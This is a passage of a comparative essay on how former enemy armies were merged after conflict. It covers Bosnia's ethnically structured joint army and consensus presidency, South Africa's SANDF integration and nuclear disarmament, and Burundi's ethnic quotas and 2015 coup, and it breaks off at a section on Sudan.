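The commission planned for 9,000 to 10,000 active soldiers. Three infantry regiments preserve the traditions of the Bosniak, Croat and Serb wartime armies, and each has three battalions. Each of the army's three infantry brigades takes one battalion from each regiment, so the brigades are mixed but their infantry battalions still follow ethnic lines. The regiments have no authority to give orders, and the plan gave each a headquarters of fewer than ten people to look after ceremonies and traditions. Recruits can state which regiment they prefer, and nobody has to join one against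 their will.

The defense minister, the chief of the joint staff and the two main commanders each have two deputies, and the plan required each group of three to include all three peoples.

Bosnia's army used bloc integration up to the battalion and mixing above it. Republika Srpska's defense minister argued unsuccessfully for whole brigades of one people, according to a history of the reform that John Andreas Olsen co-wrote. A brigade has its own headquarters, artillery and engineers, so a Serb brigade could have left as a small army, much as Lebanon's brigades did in 1984, whereas a Serb battalion would leave with little more than its infantry.

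### How one member can stop a decision

Orders run from the presidency to the defense minister, then to the chief of the joint staff, the operational commander and finally the brigades. The presidency has to act by consensus, so any member can veto an order at the first step.

In August 2021 wildfires spread through Herzegovina, in the south of the country, and local authorities asked the army for helicopters. According to bne IntelliNews' *Political rifts stymie efforts to fight wildfires in Bosnia*, the law required all three members of the presidency to agree, and the Serb member, Milorad Dodik, reportedly blocked the request. To block it, he only had to withhold his consent, and the vital-interest procedure, with its vote in an entity's assembly, was not used.

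The other two members, Željko Komšić and Šefik Džaferović, looked for ways around him. N1's *Komsic asks NATO, EUFOR to help extinguish wildfires in BiH* (2021) reported on August 12 that Komšić had asked NATO's headquarters in Sarajevo and EUFOR, the European Union's force in Bosnia, for helicopters. Four days later both men asked the High Representative, by then the German politician Christian Schmidt, to use his powers. Croatian aircraft helped fight one of the fires under an agreement between Croatia and Bosnia. On August 23, according to N1's *BiH Def Min* (2021), the defense minister said that Bosnia's own helicopters and experienced crews were ready and needed only the presidency's decision.

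FENA's *BiH Presidency approves the holding of Quick Response 2021 military exercise* reported that the presidency approved EUFOR's annual exercise that same month by majority vote, without Dodik. Allowing foreign troops to train in Bosnia thus required only two votes, fewer than the three needed to send Bosnian helicopters to fight a fire.

### What deadlock cost and what it prevented

The presidency failed to agree on the helicopters more than once. In March 2022 Džaferović's office, a party to the dispute, said that Dodik had never approved their use, as N1's *Not once did Dodik approve the use of BiH Army helicopters* (2022) reported. The presidency did agree on another occasion, which Schmidt publicly welcomed. Deadlock has also spread beyond the army's operations. After the 2018 election, a dispute over Bosnia's bid to join NATO kept a government from being formed for more than ten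 months, according to KSL's *Bosnia's bid to form a new govt fails over divisions on NATO*. At a session in August 2021, Dodik voted against every decision on the agenda, and ambassadors' appointments stalled along with defense business.

In return, no side can lawfully turn the army on another. The Bosniak and Croat members cannot order it into Republika Srpska, and a Serb member cannot use it to defend a secession. The danger of letting one politician stop the army depends on how often a country needs it. The commission judged in 2005 that Bosnia faced no risk of conventional attack, since its neighbors were NATO members or wanted to be. The danger would be far greater for a country with a hostile neighbor.

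### Outside enforcement in place of trust

Bosnia's leaders could merge their armies without trusting one another because outsiders could punish a breach. But different outsiders held the political authority and the troops. The High Representative can overrule Bosnian politicians, while EUFOR, which took over from NATO's force in December 2004, has troops but cannot pass laws. According to Austria's army, the High Representative is not in EUFOR's chain of command.

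High Representatives imposed the flag, the currency and a common license plate when Bosnian politicians could not agree on them. This kept the state running but gave politicians less reason to compromise, since they could leave unpopular decisions to a foreigner. When Komšić and Džaferović could not persuade Dodik in 2021, they appealed to Schmidt.

The prospect of NATO membership encouraged the merger. The commission wrote that NATO would not accept a country with "two armies and three ministries of defence", and Bosnia joined the Partnership for Peace within a year of the merger. This incentive lost its effect when Bosnian Serb leaders turned against membership, and Bosnia is still outside the alliance. American attention also faded. The Polish think tank OSW (2025) traces this to the failure of a package of constitutional reforms soon after the merger, which relieved local leaders of pressure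 to make further changes. The armies merged while that pressure was still strong, and later attempts at political reform failed.

### The crisis of 2025 and the missions in 2026

In February 2025 Bosnia's state court sentenced Dodik, by then president of Republika Srpska, to a year in prison and banned him from office for six years for defying the High Representative. The entity's authorities responded by passing laws that in effect banned state courts and police from its territory and by drafting their own constitution. Scoop's *Security Council Urged To Stand Firm* reported that Schmidt saw hints of secession in these steps but no signs yet of a security crisis. In June, with the dispute unresolved, the joint army hosted a planned exercise with EUFOR.

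The state's institutions removed Dodik from office. According to International IDEA's *Bosnia and Herzegovina* (2025), an appeals panel upheld his conviction, the electoral commission revoked his mandate that August, and his prison sentence became a fine. The Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, PACE, found "cause for hope" in later decisions that reversed some of the attacks on the state. But Dodik's ally Siniša Karan won the early election to replace him, according to IMUNA's *Crisis 2026 Update Brief*, a background paper for students.

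Dodik had threatened in 2022 to split the joint army and form a Serb one. *Bosnia in Deadlock as Serbs Strain for Exit* notes that Republika Srpska's leaders have generally not carried out such threats. Few if any countries would recognize a breakaway state, and the entity's territory is in two separate parts.

The High Representative's office has since weakened. Schmidt resigned in June 2026 under pressure from the Trump administration, according to Glas Slavonije's *Vijeće sigurnosti UN-a produžilo mandat EUFOR-u, većina poduprla OHR* (2026). The governments that oversee Dayton could not agree on a successor. Telegrafi's *US warns of review of presence in Bosnia after clashes with Europe* reported that Washington backed an Italian diplomat and most European states a French one, and that the US embassy said the split was forcing it to reconsider its part in the international bodies in Bosnia.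 An American diplomat, Louis Crishock, became acting High Representative and still held the post at the end of October. Oslobođenje's *Crishock kaže da može koristiti bonske ovlasti* (2026) reported in July that Crishock claims the full Bonn powers but wants Bosnian politicians to solve their own problems.

EUFOR's position is firmer. On October 30 the Security Council unanimously renewed authorization for it and for NATO's presence for another 12 months, according to Xinhua's *UN Security Council renews authorization of EU-led stabilization force* (2026). Most Council members also backed the High Representative's office and its powers. Bosnia had held peaceful elections on October 4. But Britain's ambassador told the Council that obstruction of state institutions continued, according to Federalna's *Sjednica Vijeća sigurnosti UN-a* (2026).

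Even Bosnian Serb leaders accept EUFOR within limits. SRNA's *It is never a good time to invite a foreign military power* carries an undated statement in which a Serb politician accused two members of the presidency of trying to use the force for "political calculations", but said that Republika Srpska supported its existing mission.

### Did the merger keep the peace?

The armies merged after ten years of peace, so the merger cannot explain why peace held during that decade. The merger was partly a result of peace. The commission wrote that state-level command had become possible because security had improved. Serbia had also changed governments, and the new one had sent the wartime leader Slobodan Milošević to The Hague in 2001. And the forces had shrunk so much that even separate armies would have been far less dangerous than those of 1995.

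The merger left would-be secessionists without a ready army. In 2001 the Croat party could appeal to an existing Croat corps, while Dodik would later have had to build an army from scattered battalions, the police or new recruits. This probably made secession less attractive, but so did the lack of foreign recognition and the presence of EUFOR. The OHR's *69th Report of the High Representative* (2026) called security "stable but fragile" and credited EUFOR with a stabilizing role. Bosnia's merged army has always had foreign troops beside it, so nobody knows whether the battalions would stay together if the Security Council declined to renew EUFOR's mandate.

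## South Africa: several forces merged as power passed to the majority

South Africa's white government gave up power in 1994 after four years of negotiation, and its army merged with the guerrillas who had fought it. Like Bosnia's settlement, South Africa's had to reassure people who feared domination. But its main guarantees had end dates, no group received a lasting veto over the army, and no foreign troops enforced the terms.

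Under apartheid, the system of racial rule that the National Party built after 1948, black South Africans had no vote in national elections. In February 1990 President F. W. de Klerk legalized the African National Congress (ANC), the main liberation movement, and freed Nelson Mandela. The ANC could expect to win any free election, but it was far weaker militarily than the government. Mashike's *The Formation of the South African National Defence Force* cites a 1991 estimate that the ANC's armed wing, uMkhonto we Sizwe (MK), had about 10,000 fighters. The government's South African Defence Force (SADF) had 77,400 active members, with aircraft, warships and heavy weapons. Both sides could foresee a shift in power of the kind that Fearon describes. The National Party would lose control of the state at the first free election, but it still had an army it could use to prevent one.

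### Guarantees with an end date

The National Party first wanted permanent protection. In 1991 it proposed a collective presidency with a rotating chair that would decide by consensus, much like the one Bosnia later adopted. The ANC refused. In 1992 Joe Slovo, a Communist leader allied with the ANC, suggested "sunset clauses" as a compromise. Power-sharing would be compulsory for a fixed number of years and then lapse. Slovo also wanted to protect the jobs and pensions of the old state's employees. He argued that the ANC had not defeated the government, and that officials and soldiers who feared for their livelihoods could wreck a new state from within.

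The interim constitution of 1993 followed this approach. A party with at least 20 of the 400 seats in the National Assembly could claim cabinet posts in proportion to its seats, and a party with at least 80 could name a deputy president. The resulting Government of National Unity was to last until 1999. The cabinet was to seek consensus, but the smaller parties had no veto. Members of the SADF kept their jobs. According to Mashike, fear of a civil war or a coup also led the ANC to accept an amnesty for people who fully disclosed their political crimes.

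In the election of April 1994 the ANC won 252 seats and the National Party 82, just enough to make de Klerk a deputy president. The Inkatha Freedom Party, a mainly Zulu party that had fought the ANC for years, won 43 and also joined the cabinet. The ANC lacked the two-thirds majority it needed to write the permanent constitution alone, but the text adopted in May 1996 gave no party a right to cabinet seats after 1999. De Klerk objected to this and took the National Party out of the government at the end of June, three years early. The army did not intervene, and Inkatha stayed in the cabinet.

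A temporary guarantee can help with the commitment problem, even though the stronger side can do as it likes after the guarantee expires. An officer close to retirement, for example, needs protection only until he draws his pension. Delay also makes the shift in power more gradual, which can leave room for a deal. The permanent constitution gave the minority further protection through a bill of rights and the separation of powers between parliament, the government and the courts.

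### The peacekeeping force of 1994

Before the election, the parties tried out a joint force. The Transitional Executive Council, a multiparty body that oversaw the government during the campaign, set up a National Peacekeeping Force to contain political violence. *The Life and Death of South Africa's National Peacekeeping Force* (1995) lists its three main contingents as 1,131 soldiers from the SADF, 1,088 from MK and 1,089 from the army of Transkei. Transkei was one of four "homelands" that the apartheid government treated as independent black states.

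Command was also shared, with an SADF general and an MK commander co-chairing the council that supervised the force. The force's commander, Gabriel Ramushwana, had ruled Venda, another homeland, and gave up an ANC candidacy to take the post. The Transitional Executive Council resisted appointing a deputy, presumably because the deputy would have had to come from the SADF.

Ramushwana took full-time command on February 8, and the force went into action in April. The coordinator of its Commonwealth trainers called the degree of integration in the camp "extraordinary". But there had also been a pay strike, and the force dismissed about 1,000 members, most of them MK soldiers who were absent without leave.

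The peacekeepers served mainly in the East Rand, a group of townships near Johannesburg where supporters of the ANC and Inkatha were killing each other. The police force Inkatha controlled had supplied no recruits, which strengthened Inkatha's suspicion that the peacekeepers favored the ANC. Ramushwana said members of pro-ANC militias fired at Inkatha's hostels from beside his vehicles. A source inside the peacekeeping force said MK soldiers passed its plans to the same militias. According to one newspaper, soldiers told a battalion commander to let them search an Inkatha hostel for weapons or leave the base. The MK co-chairman reportedly began involving himself in tactics during the fighting. The SADF soon returned to the townships, and the new government disbanded the peacekeeping force after the election.

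The force had only about two months to prepare before going to one of the most violent places in the country. Barnard and Swanepoel, in *Die Suid-Afrikaanse Nasionale Vredesmag in Militere Perspektief*, blame the choice of commander and problems in training. One partner may also not have wanted the force to succeed. Some critics suspected SADF officers of keeping it small by offering it cramped quarters while other bases were half empty. The episode is therefore weak evidence that joint command cannot work. But more training alone would not have stopped soldiers from helping their own side, and equal contingents did not make the force look neutral to a party that had no contingent in it.

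### Guerrillas join an intact army

The South African National Defence Force (SANDF) came into being on April 27, 1994, during the election. It combined the SADF, the four homeland armies, MK and later the Azanian People's Liberation Army (APLA). APLA belonged to the Pan Africanist Congress, a smaller liberation movement that had stayed outside the transitional council, and the government had to amend the interim constitution to admit its fighters. About 2,000 members of an Inkatha force followed in 1996, for political balance, but entered as new recruits at the lowest rank. Mashike gives these figures, from the defense department's final report, for the other forces:

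| Force | Names submitted | Joined | Still serving, November 2004 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| SADF | 82,705 | 82,705 | 37,233 |
| Homeland armies | 11,039 | 11,039 | 5,402 |
| MK | 32,156 | 14,791 | 9,313 |
| APLA | 9,864 | 6,421 | 4,244 |
| Total | 135,764 | 114,956 | 56,192 |

Only half of the listed guerrillas joined. Another 9,809 took a payment to leave or had a payment made to their families, and nearly 11,000 never appeared. Guerrilla armies keep poor records, and MK's commanders had also listed township militia members they had trained. To check doubtful claims, an SADF general asked applicants to draw the camp in Angola where they said they had served.

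The guerrillas joined the merged force as individuals, while the SADF in effect entered as a bloc and kept its structure, ranks and posts. SADF officers had also dominated the planning. Le Roux (2005), in *The post-apartheid South African military*, quotes a recollection that one senior SADF officer thought his side got more than 80 percent of what it wanted.

Many former guerrillas would have preferred to dissolve every force and start again, and Namibia had disbanded its armed groups before independence. Andrew Masondo, a general from the liberation side, told Mashike that South Africa needed a working army while political violence continued. Keeping SADF soldiers in their jobs also made it harder for opponents of the transition to recruit them.

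Mashike concludes that the SADF absorbed the other forces. Newcomers received service numbers beginning with 94 or 96, so a commander could recognize them at a glance, while SADF members kept their old numbers. SADF instructors ran the training and used the old curriculum. Le Roux finds elements of both absorption and integration, because the SADF dominated technically but the ANC had the political authority. Le Roux's description fits better, because the old officers' control over training did not give them the right to decide when the army fought.

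### Ranks and British monitoring

A placement board set each guerrilla's rank based on education, experience, age and test results. It often placed MK members a grade or two below their MK rank. One MK lieutenant colonel became a major because he was 26 and the SADF's majors were at least 35. Applicants learned to claim a rank two grades above the one they wanted. People without school certificates took an aptitude test scored from 1 to 9. A score of 6 qualified them as potential officers, and those who scored below 3 could not join.

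The British Military Advisory and Training Team sat on the boards, checked training standards and settled disputes. Le Roux credits the team with much of the process's eventual credibility, but an APLA colonel told Mashike that it protected the SADF's interests. An MK major said the team had few disputes to settle because MK's members did not know the rules of a conventional army well enough to challenge decisions.

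According to South African History Online, the British team accused the army's commanders of delaying the integration of former guerrillas, and its correspondence with the army's chief went to a parliamentary committee. But the team could only advise and report, so it was not a guarantor.

The complaints about rank had some basis. In late 2000 the defense department began reviewing 2,015 former guerrillas who were still serving. It raised the ranks of 384, including 106 noncommissioned officers who became officers.

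### Walkouts and shootings

The worst disorder began in the camps where guerrillas waited to be placed. The SADF could supply only 2,000 of the 16,000 beds needed, although a few years earlier it had regularly taken in up to 20,000 white conscripts at a time. Food was bad, pay arrived late and some people waited for months with nothing to do. In 1994 most of the roughly 6,800 MK members in the camps left without permission. Most came back within two weeks, but more than 2,200 soon walked out again. Mandela told the absentees to leave the army or return and face a court-martial, and most returned.

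These were protests over conditions and treatment. The men did not leave to form a rival force, and Mandela, unlike Lebanon's Nabih Berri in 1984, told soldiers from his own movement to obey. This also won him respect among the old army's generals.

Racial hostility lasted longer. On September 16, 1999, Lieutenant Sibusiso Madubela killed seven white colleagues and a white civilian at the Tempe base near Bloemfontein before another soldier shot him dead. The British team had already warned of hardening racial attitudes in a battalion at Bloemfontein. Masondo and the defense minister denied that race explained the killings, but in 2001 an official inquiry found racism in the force, including verbal abuse, assaults and the exclusion of black officers from decisions. Black soldiers also shot white colleagues at other bases.

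None of this split the army. Sustainable Security's *The Missing Link(s) Between Military Integration and Civil War Resumption* reports that violence among recruits did not collapse any of the eleven mergers studied by Krebs, Licklider and their colleagues. In South Africa, rebels would also have had trouble finding a political leader to follow, because the ANC already governed and could expect to gain more control of the army by waiting.

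### Changes in the officer corps

Mandela kept General Georg Meiring, the last chief of the apartheid-era force, in command. Many observers thought he did so partly to keep white officers loyal. Siphiwe Nyanda, a former MK commander, became chief of staff in June 1994. Peace Accords Matrix's *Reintegration* counts almost 1,700 former guerrillas among the officers in 1996. They made up about 10 percent of regular officers, and 11 of them were generals.

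The Los Angeles Times' *South Africa Military Chief Quits Over Report of Alleged Coup Plot* reported that Meiring resigned in 1998 after giving Mandela uncorroborated evidence of a plot that the government said had never existed. Nyanda, whom the intelligence report had named as one of the plotters, replaced him and became the first black chief of the defense force.

The makeup of the force changed quickly overall but more slowly in the middle ranks. By le Roux's figures, the white share fell from 45 percent in 1994 to 25 percent in 2003, while the black African share rose from 38 to 62 percent. White former SADF members still filled about 65 percent of middle management. According to a parliamentary reply published by the People's Assembly, the force in 2018 still had 1,166 lieutenant colonels from the SADF and the homeland armies, compared with 384 from the liberation armies. But all nine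 officers above the rank of major general were former guerrillas.

Many SADF members left through normal retirement, resignation or a voluntary severance package. The size of the package depended on pension contributions, so people with long service in the old forces received the most. By 2004 the army had lost 55 percent of the SADF members who had joined it, but only 36 percent of the former guerrillas. It had also recruited more than 18,000 people who had not served in any of the old forces.

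This gradual change was expensive. *The Critical Component* (Higgs 1998) shows that personnel took 45 percent of the defense budget in 1997-98, up from 18 percent in 1989-90, while equipment fell from 43 to 14 percent. The force also lost skilled staff. *The South African National Defence Force, 1994-2009* (Wessels 2011) reports that 298 pilots and 1,684 technicians resigned from the air force between 2001 and 2009.

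### Shared control or orderly handover?

This looks most like shared control in the first four years. The National Party and the ANC sat in one cabinet until 1996, and until 1998 an ANC president relied on a general who had served the apartheid government. The old officers could have obstructed orders or supported a coup, so the ANC needed their cooperation as well as its own majority. SADF veterans still made up half the force in 2004.

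The ANC had a majority from the start, its president was commander in chief, and the National Party could not lawfully stop the government from using the army. When the National Party left the cabinet, the government carried on without it. The generals' retirements and the end of guaranteed cabinet seats then removed most of what the old rulers had kept. Burundi, by contrast, wrote ethnic quotas for its army into its constitution and set no fixed end date for them.

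The whole settlement is therefore better described as an orderly handover, although for a period each side depended on the other. The ANC had lawful authority, but its former enemies ran the only army capable of carrying out its orders. The ANC had little reason to break the bargain early, since elections, retirement and recruitment were all shifting control to it.

It is harder to say how much the guarantees persuaded the National Party. Le Roux points out that isolation, economic pressure, mass protest and armed struggle had already forced it to reconsider its policies. The sunset clauses probably made defeat easier to accept, but they might not have persuaded a government that still expected to win. Sunset clauses also suit rivals who agree on which of them will eventually take over, so two rivals who both mean to keep control permanently could not use them in the same way.

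### Destroying the nuclear weapons

South Africa's rulers also had nuclear weapons, which they dismantled and did not share or hand over. By 1989 the country had six nuclear bombs and an unfinished seventh. The program answered directly to the head of government, and only about 400 people worked on it at any one time. De Klerk became president in September 1989 and within two weeks appointed a committee to review the program, according to *White Elephants* (Babbage, 2004). The government closed the enrichment plant in February 1990 and finished dismantling the bombs in early July 1991. South Africa joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty on July 10, but de Klerk did not tell the public about the bombs until March 1993.

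De Klerk said the bombs had lost their purpose because Cuban troops were leaving Angola and the Soviet Union was cutting its aid to South Africa's enemies. He also said they hindered better foreign relations. Babbage finds this explanation insufficient, because the program was cheap and secret and no other country had destroyed its own arsenal when a threat receded. She argues that de Klerk wanted to keep the bombs from a future ANC government, which might use them or pass the technology to its allies. The Council on Foreign Relations also thinks the timing suggests such a fear. De Klerk denies it, as The National Interest's *Why South Africa Built Nuclear Weapons and Gave Up Nuclear Weapons* notes. Liberman's *The Rise and Fall of the South African Bomb* (2001) draws on dozens of interviews with policymakers and considers other influences too, including organizational politics and international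 pressure.

Fear of an ANC bomb was probably one motive for disarmament among several. The timing cannot settle the dispute, because the Cold War was ending just as majority rule began to look likely. Secrecy matters less than Babbage suggests. South Africa could hide its bombs, but everyone could see that it had not joined the treaty, and it could not join honestly while it kept them. De Klerk's denial is also weak evidence, since admitting this motive would have insulted the ANC and made disarmament look less principled.

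Whatever its motive, de Klerk's government made this decision alone. It had sole custody of the bombs and destroyed them without asking the ANC, which was about to take power. Some ANC members later argued that joining the treaty was not enough to prove that South Africa had disarmed, and international inspectors had to verify the dismantling afterward.

Destroying the bombs was also easier because they were not decisive in the struggle over apartheid, though they might have threatened neighboring states. Babbage cites the argument that nuclear weapons could not deter a revolt inside the country. The National Party therefore gave up little that it could have used against the ANC. It could not dismantle the army in the same way, because the army protected the party's supporters during the transition and the next government needed it from the first day.

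## Burundi: equal ethnic quotas in the army

In Burundi, as in South Africa, a minority's army merged with its former enemies while the majority's main party took over the government. But Burundi's settlement barred any ethnic group from filling more than half of the army, a protection that white South Africans did not get. Old soldiers who served in the mixed force seem to have become less prejudiced. In 2015 part of the army nevertheless tried to overthrow the president, who then purged it.

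### Why control of the army mattered most

About 85 percent of Burundians are Hutu and most of the others are Tutsi, but Tutsi officers long dominated the army. Three officers ruled the country in turn between 1966 and 1993, each taking power in a coup, according to International Crisis Group's *Insights from the Burundian Crisis (I)*. In 1972 the army put down a Hutu uprising and then killed at least 100,000 Hutu, by most estimates.

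In 1993 voters elected the first Hutu president, Melchior Ndadaye, and soldiers murdered him in a coup attempt a few months later. Hutu then massacred Tutsi civilians, the army killed Hutu in reprisal, and Hutu soldiers deserted to start a rebellion against what they called a "mono-ethnic" army. Samii (2011), in *Microdynamics of War-to-Peace Transitions*, puts the war's death toll at some 300,000.

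Each group therefore had reason to fear an army that the other controlled. Hutu had won an election, and within months the army had killed their president. Tutsi were too few to expect to win elections, and many saw the army as their only protection against massacre. Kristen Harkness described the resulting dilemma in a talk announced in the University of Notre Dame's *Barriers to Peace* (2012). Rebels would not trust a settlement that kept them out of the army, but admitting them could drive extremists in the army to violence.

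### Quotas for ethnic groups and for movements

The Arusha agreement of August 2000 limited every ethnic group to 50 percent of the army for as long as the Senate decided. The stated purpose was to prevent genocide and coups. Recruits would join individually, and command posts would go to officers on merit, subject to ethnic balance.

Under the agreement, only the president could authorize the use of the army. He had to consult other authorities and inform parliament, but he did not need their consent. Tutsi politicians could not block an order, unlike the members of Bosnia's presidency, any one of whom can.

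Neither of the two main Hutu rebel movements signed. A transitional government took office in November 2001, with a Tutsi president for 18 months and then a Hutu one. The larger rebel movement, the CNDD-FDD, joined two years later. The *Pretoria Protocol on Political, Defence and Security Power Sharing in Burundi* (2003) gave it four ministries, 15 seats in the National Assembly and the following shares of the security forces:

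| Posts | Government side | CNDD-FDD | Ethnic rule |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Army general staff and officers | 60% | 40% | Command posts half Hutu, half Tutsi |
| Police general staff | 65% | 35% | Half Hutu, half Tutsi |
| Intelligence general staff | 65% | 35% | Half Hutu, half Tutsi, but the president makes the final choice |

The army thus had one quota for movements and another for ethnic groups. If command posts followed the 60-40 split and every CNDD-FDD officer was Hutu, the old army would have had to supply one Hutu commander for every five Tutsi to reach ethnic parity. Only the quota for movements reserved posts for the old army, since a president could meet the ethnic quota with Tutsi loyal to him.

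The president's final say over intelligence posts at first favored the transitional government. In 2005 the CNDD-FDD won the elections and its leader, Pierre Nkurunziza, became president, so this power passed to the former rebels.

The other rebel movement, the National Liberation Forces (FNL), signed a ceasefire in 2006. Two years later the government promised FNL leaders 33 posts, according to Peace Accords Matrix's *Arusha Peace and Reconciliation Agreement for Burundi*. The army began taking in small numbers of FNL fighters in 2009. After the FNL's party boycotted the 2010 elections, the government cracked down on the movement, and some of the fighters who had joined the army fled back to the bush.

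### Why the old army accepted the merger

The merged army was formed in 2004. It was to shrink to about 25,000 soldiers, half of them Hutu, so Tutsi soldiers lost the most places. Harkness's argument implies that some of them might have revolted, but the merger went smoothly.

World Politics Review's *Burundi's Military Still Key to Stability Amid Political Crisis* gives three reasons. Respected officers of the old army, such as General Germain Niyoyankana, joined the new general staff. The government paused forced discharges when soldiers protested. And from 2007 Burundi sent troops to the African Union's mission in Somalia, where a soldier officially earned $800 a month, compared with $40 at home. By 2017 a fifth of the army was in Somalia at any one time, and nearly every soldier had served there.

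Foreign troops also backed the settlement in its early years. In May 2004 the UN Security Council authorized a force of 5,650, which took over from African Union peacekeepers. Since money, foreign troops and the quotas all helped at once, the smooth merger does not show how much the quotas contributed.

### Samii's study of soldiers

Critics of ethnic quotas expect them to harden ethnic divisions, because quotas make careers depend on ethnicity. The political scientist Cyrus Samii tested this with interviews from the summer of 2007, when the merged army was about three years old.

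Members of the old army could serve in the new one only if they were under 45 in 2006. Samii compared men just below this age limit with men just above it, who had probably had similar careers and lived through the same events. Comparing all serving soldiers with discharged ones would have proved little, since the more tolerant men might have chosen to stay.

He used two-stage least squares, which accounts for the difference between being eligible to serve and actually serving. In its simplest form, the method divides the jump in an attitude at the age limit by the jump in the share of men who serve. In an invented example, 70 percent of men just under the limit serve and 20 percent of those just over it do. If a measure of prejudice is 5 points lower among the younger men, service is estimated to reduce prejudice by 5 ÷ (0.7 − 0.2) = 10 points.

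Few soldiers will tell a stranger that they dislike the other group, so Samii measured prejudice indirectly. He assigned Hutu and Tutsi interviewers at random and counted the questions each man left unanswered. If men skipped more questions with an interviewer from the other group than with one from their own, Samii treated the difference as prejudice. He also combined other answers into a score for ethnic salience, the importance a man attached to ethnicity.

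Service in the integrated army reduced prejudice on this measure and had no detectable effect on ethnic salience. Samii concludes that the evidence weighs "slightly in favor" of quotas as a way to overcome ethnic conflict. He also checked whether men on either side of the age limit differed before the merger, and whether losing income had made discharged men more hostile. He found that the shock of discharge was unlikely to explain the result.

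*Perils or Promise of Ethnic Integration?* (Samii 2013) covers only soldiers of the old army, so it doesn't measure how the merger affected former rebels. Its estimate applies to men of about 45, who may differ from young recruits. Its sample of discharged men came from lists of people registered for reintegration benefits, which left out anyone who never registered.

The study also compares service in a mixed army with civilian life. Army life may affect attitudes in other ways, so a comparison with an army of one ethnic group would better isolate the effect of mixing. People may also stay silent in an interview out of caution as well as dislike. Even so, this is unusually good evidence, because an age limit decided who could stay, and people from both groups had seen the worst of each other. But a man's willingness to answer a Hutu interviewer's questions doesn't show that he would obey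 a Hutu general in a crisis.

### The coup attempt of 2015

Such a crisis came in April 2015, when Nkurunziza announced that he would run for a third term. Opponents pointed out that Arusha allowed only two. His supporters replied that his first term did not count, because parliament, not the voters, had elected him. During the protests that followed, the army stayed neutral and some soldiers stepped between demonstrators and the police, according to International Crisis Group's *Burundi* (2017).

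On May 13, while Nkurunziza was in Tanzania, a group of officers announced that they had removed him. Their leader, Godefroid Niyombare, was a former rebel who had been the army's chief of staff and was very popular in the ruling party. Cyrille Ndayirukiye, a former defense minister from the old army, was with him. Other former rebels stayed loyal to the president, and the coup collapsed within two days. The defense minister, a Tutsi general from the old army, declared himself neutral. Nkurunziza soon dismissed him, and he fled abroad, as Digital Journal reported.

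At this point the officers were divided over the president rather than by ethnicity or wartime faction, and each camp included former rebels. International Crisis Group suggests that the merger may even have made the coup plot possible, since former enemies had got to know each other over years of working together.

The purge that followed fell more heavily on one side. Officers of the old army told Taipei Times (2015) that the authorities were targeting only them, while the army's spokesman said it arrested only people it suspected of joining the coup. Two years later, the International Federation for Human Rights (FIDH) said hundreds of Tutsi soldiers had been victims of murder, disappearance or detention, according to AP's *Burundi's government purging Tutsi army officers*. PML Daily's *Burundi purging army on ethnic lines says report* (2017) reported that Burundi's human rights minister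 called the figures exaggerated.

The government's denial is hard to believe, because International Crisis Group also found that the purge began with the old army and Tutsi officers. But the victims included former rebels who opposed the third term, such as Emmanuel Buzubona, once second in command of military intelligence. Opponents of the government killed its supporters too. Most likely, the regime cared most about loyalty to Nkurunziza and treated service in the old army as a reason for suspicion.

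Burundian military sources estimate that between 600 and 2,000 soldiers deserted, or roughly 2 to 8 percent of the army. One colonel reportedly left with about 40 men and their weapons, and deserters formed the core of a new rebel group. FIDH feared that the purge would break up the army and cause a new civil war. Violence continued, and almost 400,000 people had fled the country by 2017. But the army did not split into rival forces, and fighting did not return to anywhere near the scale of the 1993 to 2005 war.

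### Trust among soldiers and control by leaders

International Crisis Group's interviews suggest worse relations within the army than Samii's survey does. Former CNDD-FDD officers avoided the officers' mess in the capital and met in bars owned by one of their generals. They called men from the old army "little dogs", and those men called them "bushmen". These accounts date from 2016, and many came from soldiers abroad, so the crisis may have influenced them. They are also compatible with Samii's result, because prejudice can fall a lot without the two groups of officers becoming friends.

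Better relations between soldiers could not stop the president from taking control of the army. The CNDD-FDD's officers knew they did not control the army they had joined, and they built a second chain of command alongside the official one. It ran to the presidency through Adolphe Nshimirimana, a general who headed the intelligence service for years. Officers in this network could ignore their formal superiors, and political loyalty decided many promotions.

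The government filled many senior posts with Tutsi it trusted, so it could respect ethnic parity while weakening the old army's influence. Before the coup, the defense minister and the chief of staff came from different wartime camps under an unwritten rule. In 2015 Nkurunziza appointed a Tutsi defense minister who was a civilian judge and belonged to the CNDD-FDD. This kept the ethnic balance, but no one from the old army now held either post.

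The president also had other forces. The authorities never applied the agreed quotas in the police and did not apply them strictly in the intelligence service. Former rebels came to dominate both. Special units with short chains of command carried out much of the repression after 2015.

The quotas may still have restrained Nkurunziza. If the army had been drawn entirely from his own movement, he could have used it against the protesters. Instead, he relied on the police and intelligence service while the army stayed neutral. But some loyal units, a loyal police force and control of promotions were enough to keep him in power without the mixed army's full support, and by purging the army he removed many of the officers who might have refused his orders.

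Outside powers could not prevent this. The United States and the Netherlands suspended most of their military aid. In March 2016 the European Union, which funded the Somalia mission, decided it could no longer pay Burundi's soldiers through their government. The mission had been worth $52 million a year to the armed forces and another $13 million to the state budget. Burundi threatened to withdraw its troops, and the European Union could not punish Burundi without weakening a mission it wanted to keep. By early 2017 the two sides had apparently agreed to pay the soldiers through a commercial bank.

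### Where the quotas stand

In 2016 the government changed the quota for new recruits to 60 percent Hutu and 40 percent Tutsi. This did not immediately break the 50 percent limit for the whole army, but an army that keeps recruiting in that ratio will eventually be 60 percent Hutu. Soldiers from the old army are also older than the former rebels, so they retire sooner. At the end of 2016 the army forced 300 of them, mostly Tutsi, to retire.

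The 2018 constitution removed most of the other power-sharing rules that came from Arusha. It also gave the Senate five years to decide whether to end or extend ethnic quotas in the executive, the legislature and the judiciary. The Senate opened this review in July 2023. At a hearing that October, most of the ministry officials present opposed abolishing the quotas, Le Renouveau reported. The Egmont Institute, a Belgian think tank, argues that quotas have made ethnicity less important in politics but that the ruling party has evaded and eroded them, much as it did in the army.

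The review does not cover the army, but the Senate also decides how long the army's quota lasts, under the Arusha agreement and the 2004 law that created the merged force. As of 2017, the Senate had set no end date. Its seats must be split equally between Hutu and Tutsi, but the ruling party, the CNDD-FDD, won all of them in 2025, according to Burundi Times' *CNDD-FDD wins all Senate seats in Burundi's 2025 elections*. Tutsi outside the party therefore have no vote in the Senate on how long the quota lasts.

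## Sudan, South Sudan and Syria: disputes over when and how to merge

Former enemies in Bosnia, South Africa and Burundi agreed to merge their forces and did so, but in Sudan, South Sudan and Syria, disputes over a merger led to fighting several times. A faction that must give up its army by a certain date knows when it will become weaker. According to Fearon's argument about shifting power, this gives it a reason to fight while it still can. The other side may expect this and attack first.

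### Sudan from 1972 to 1983

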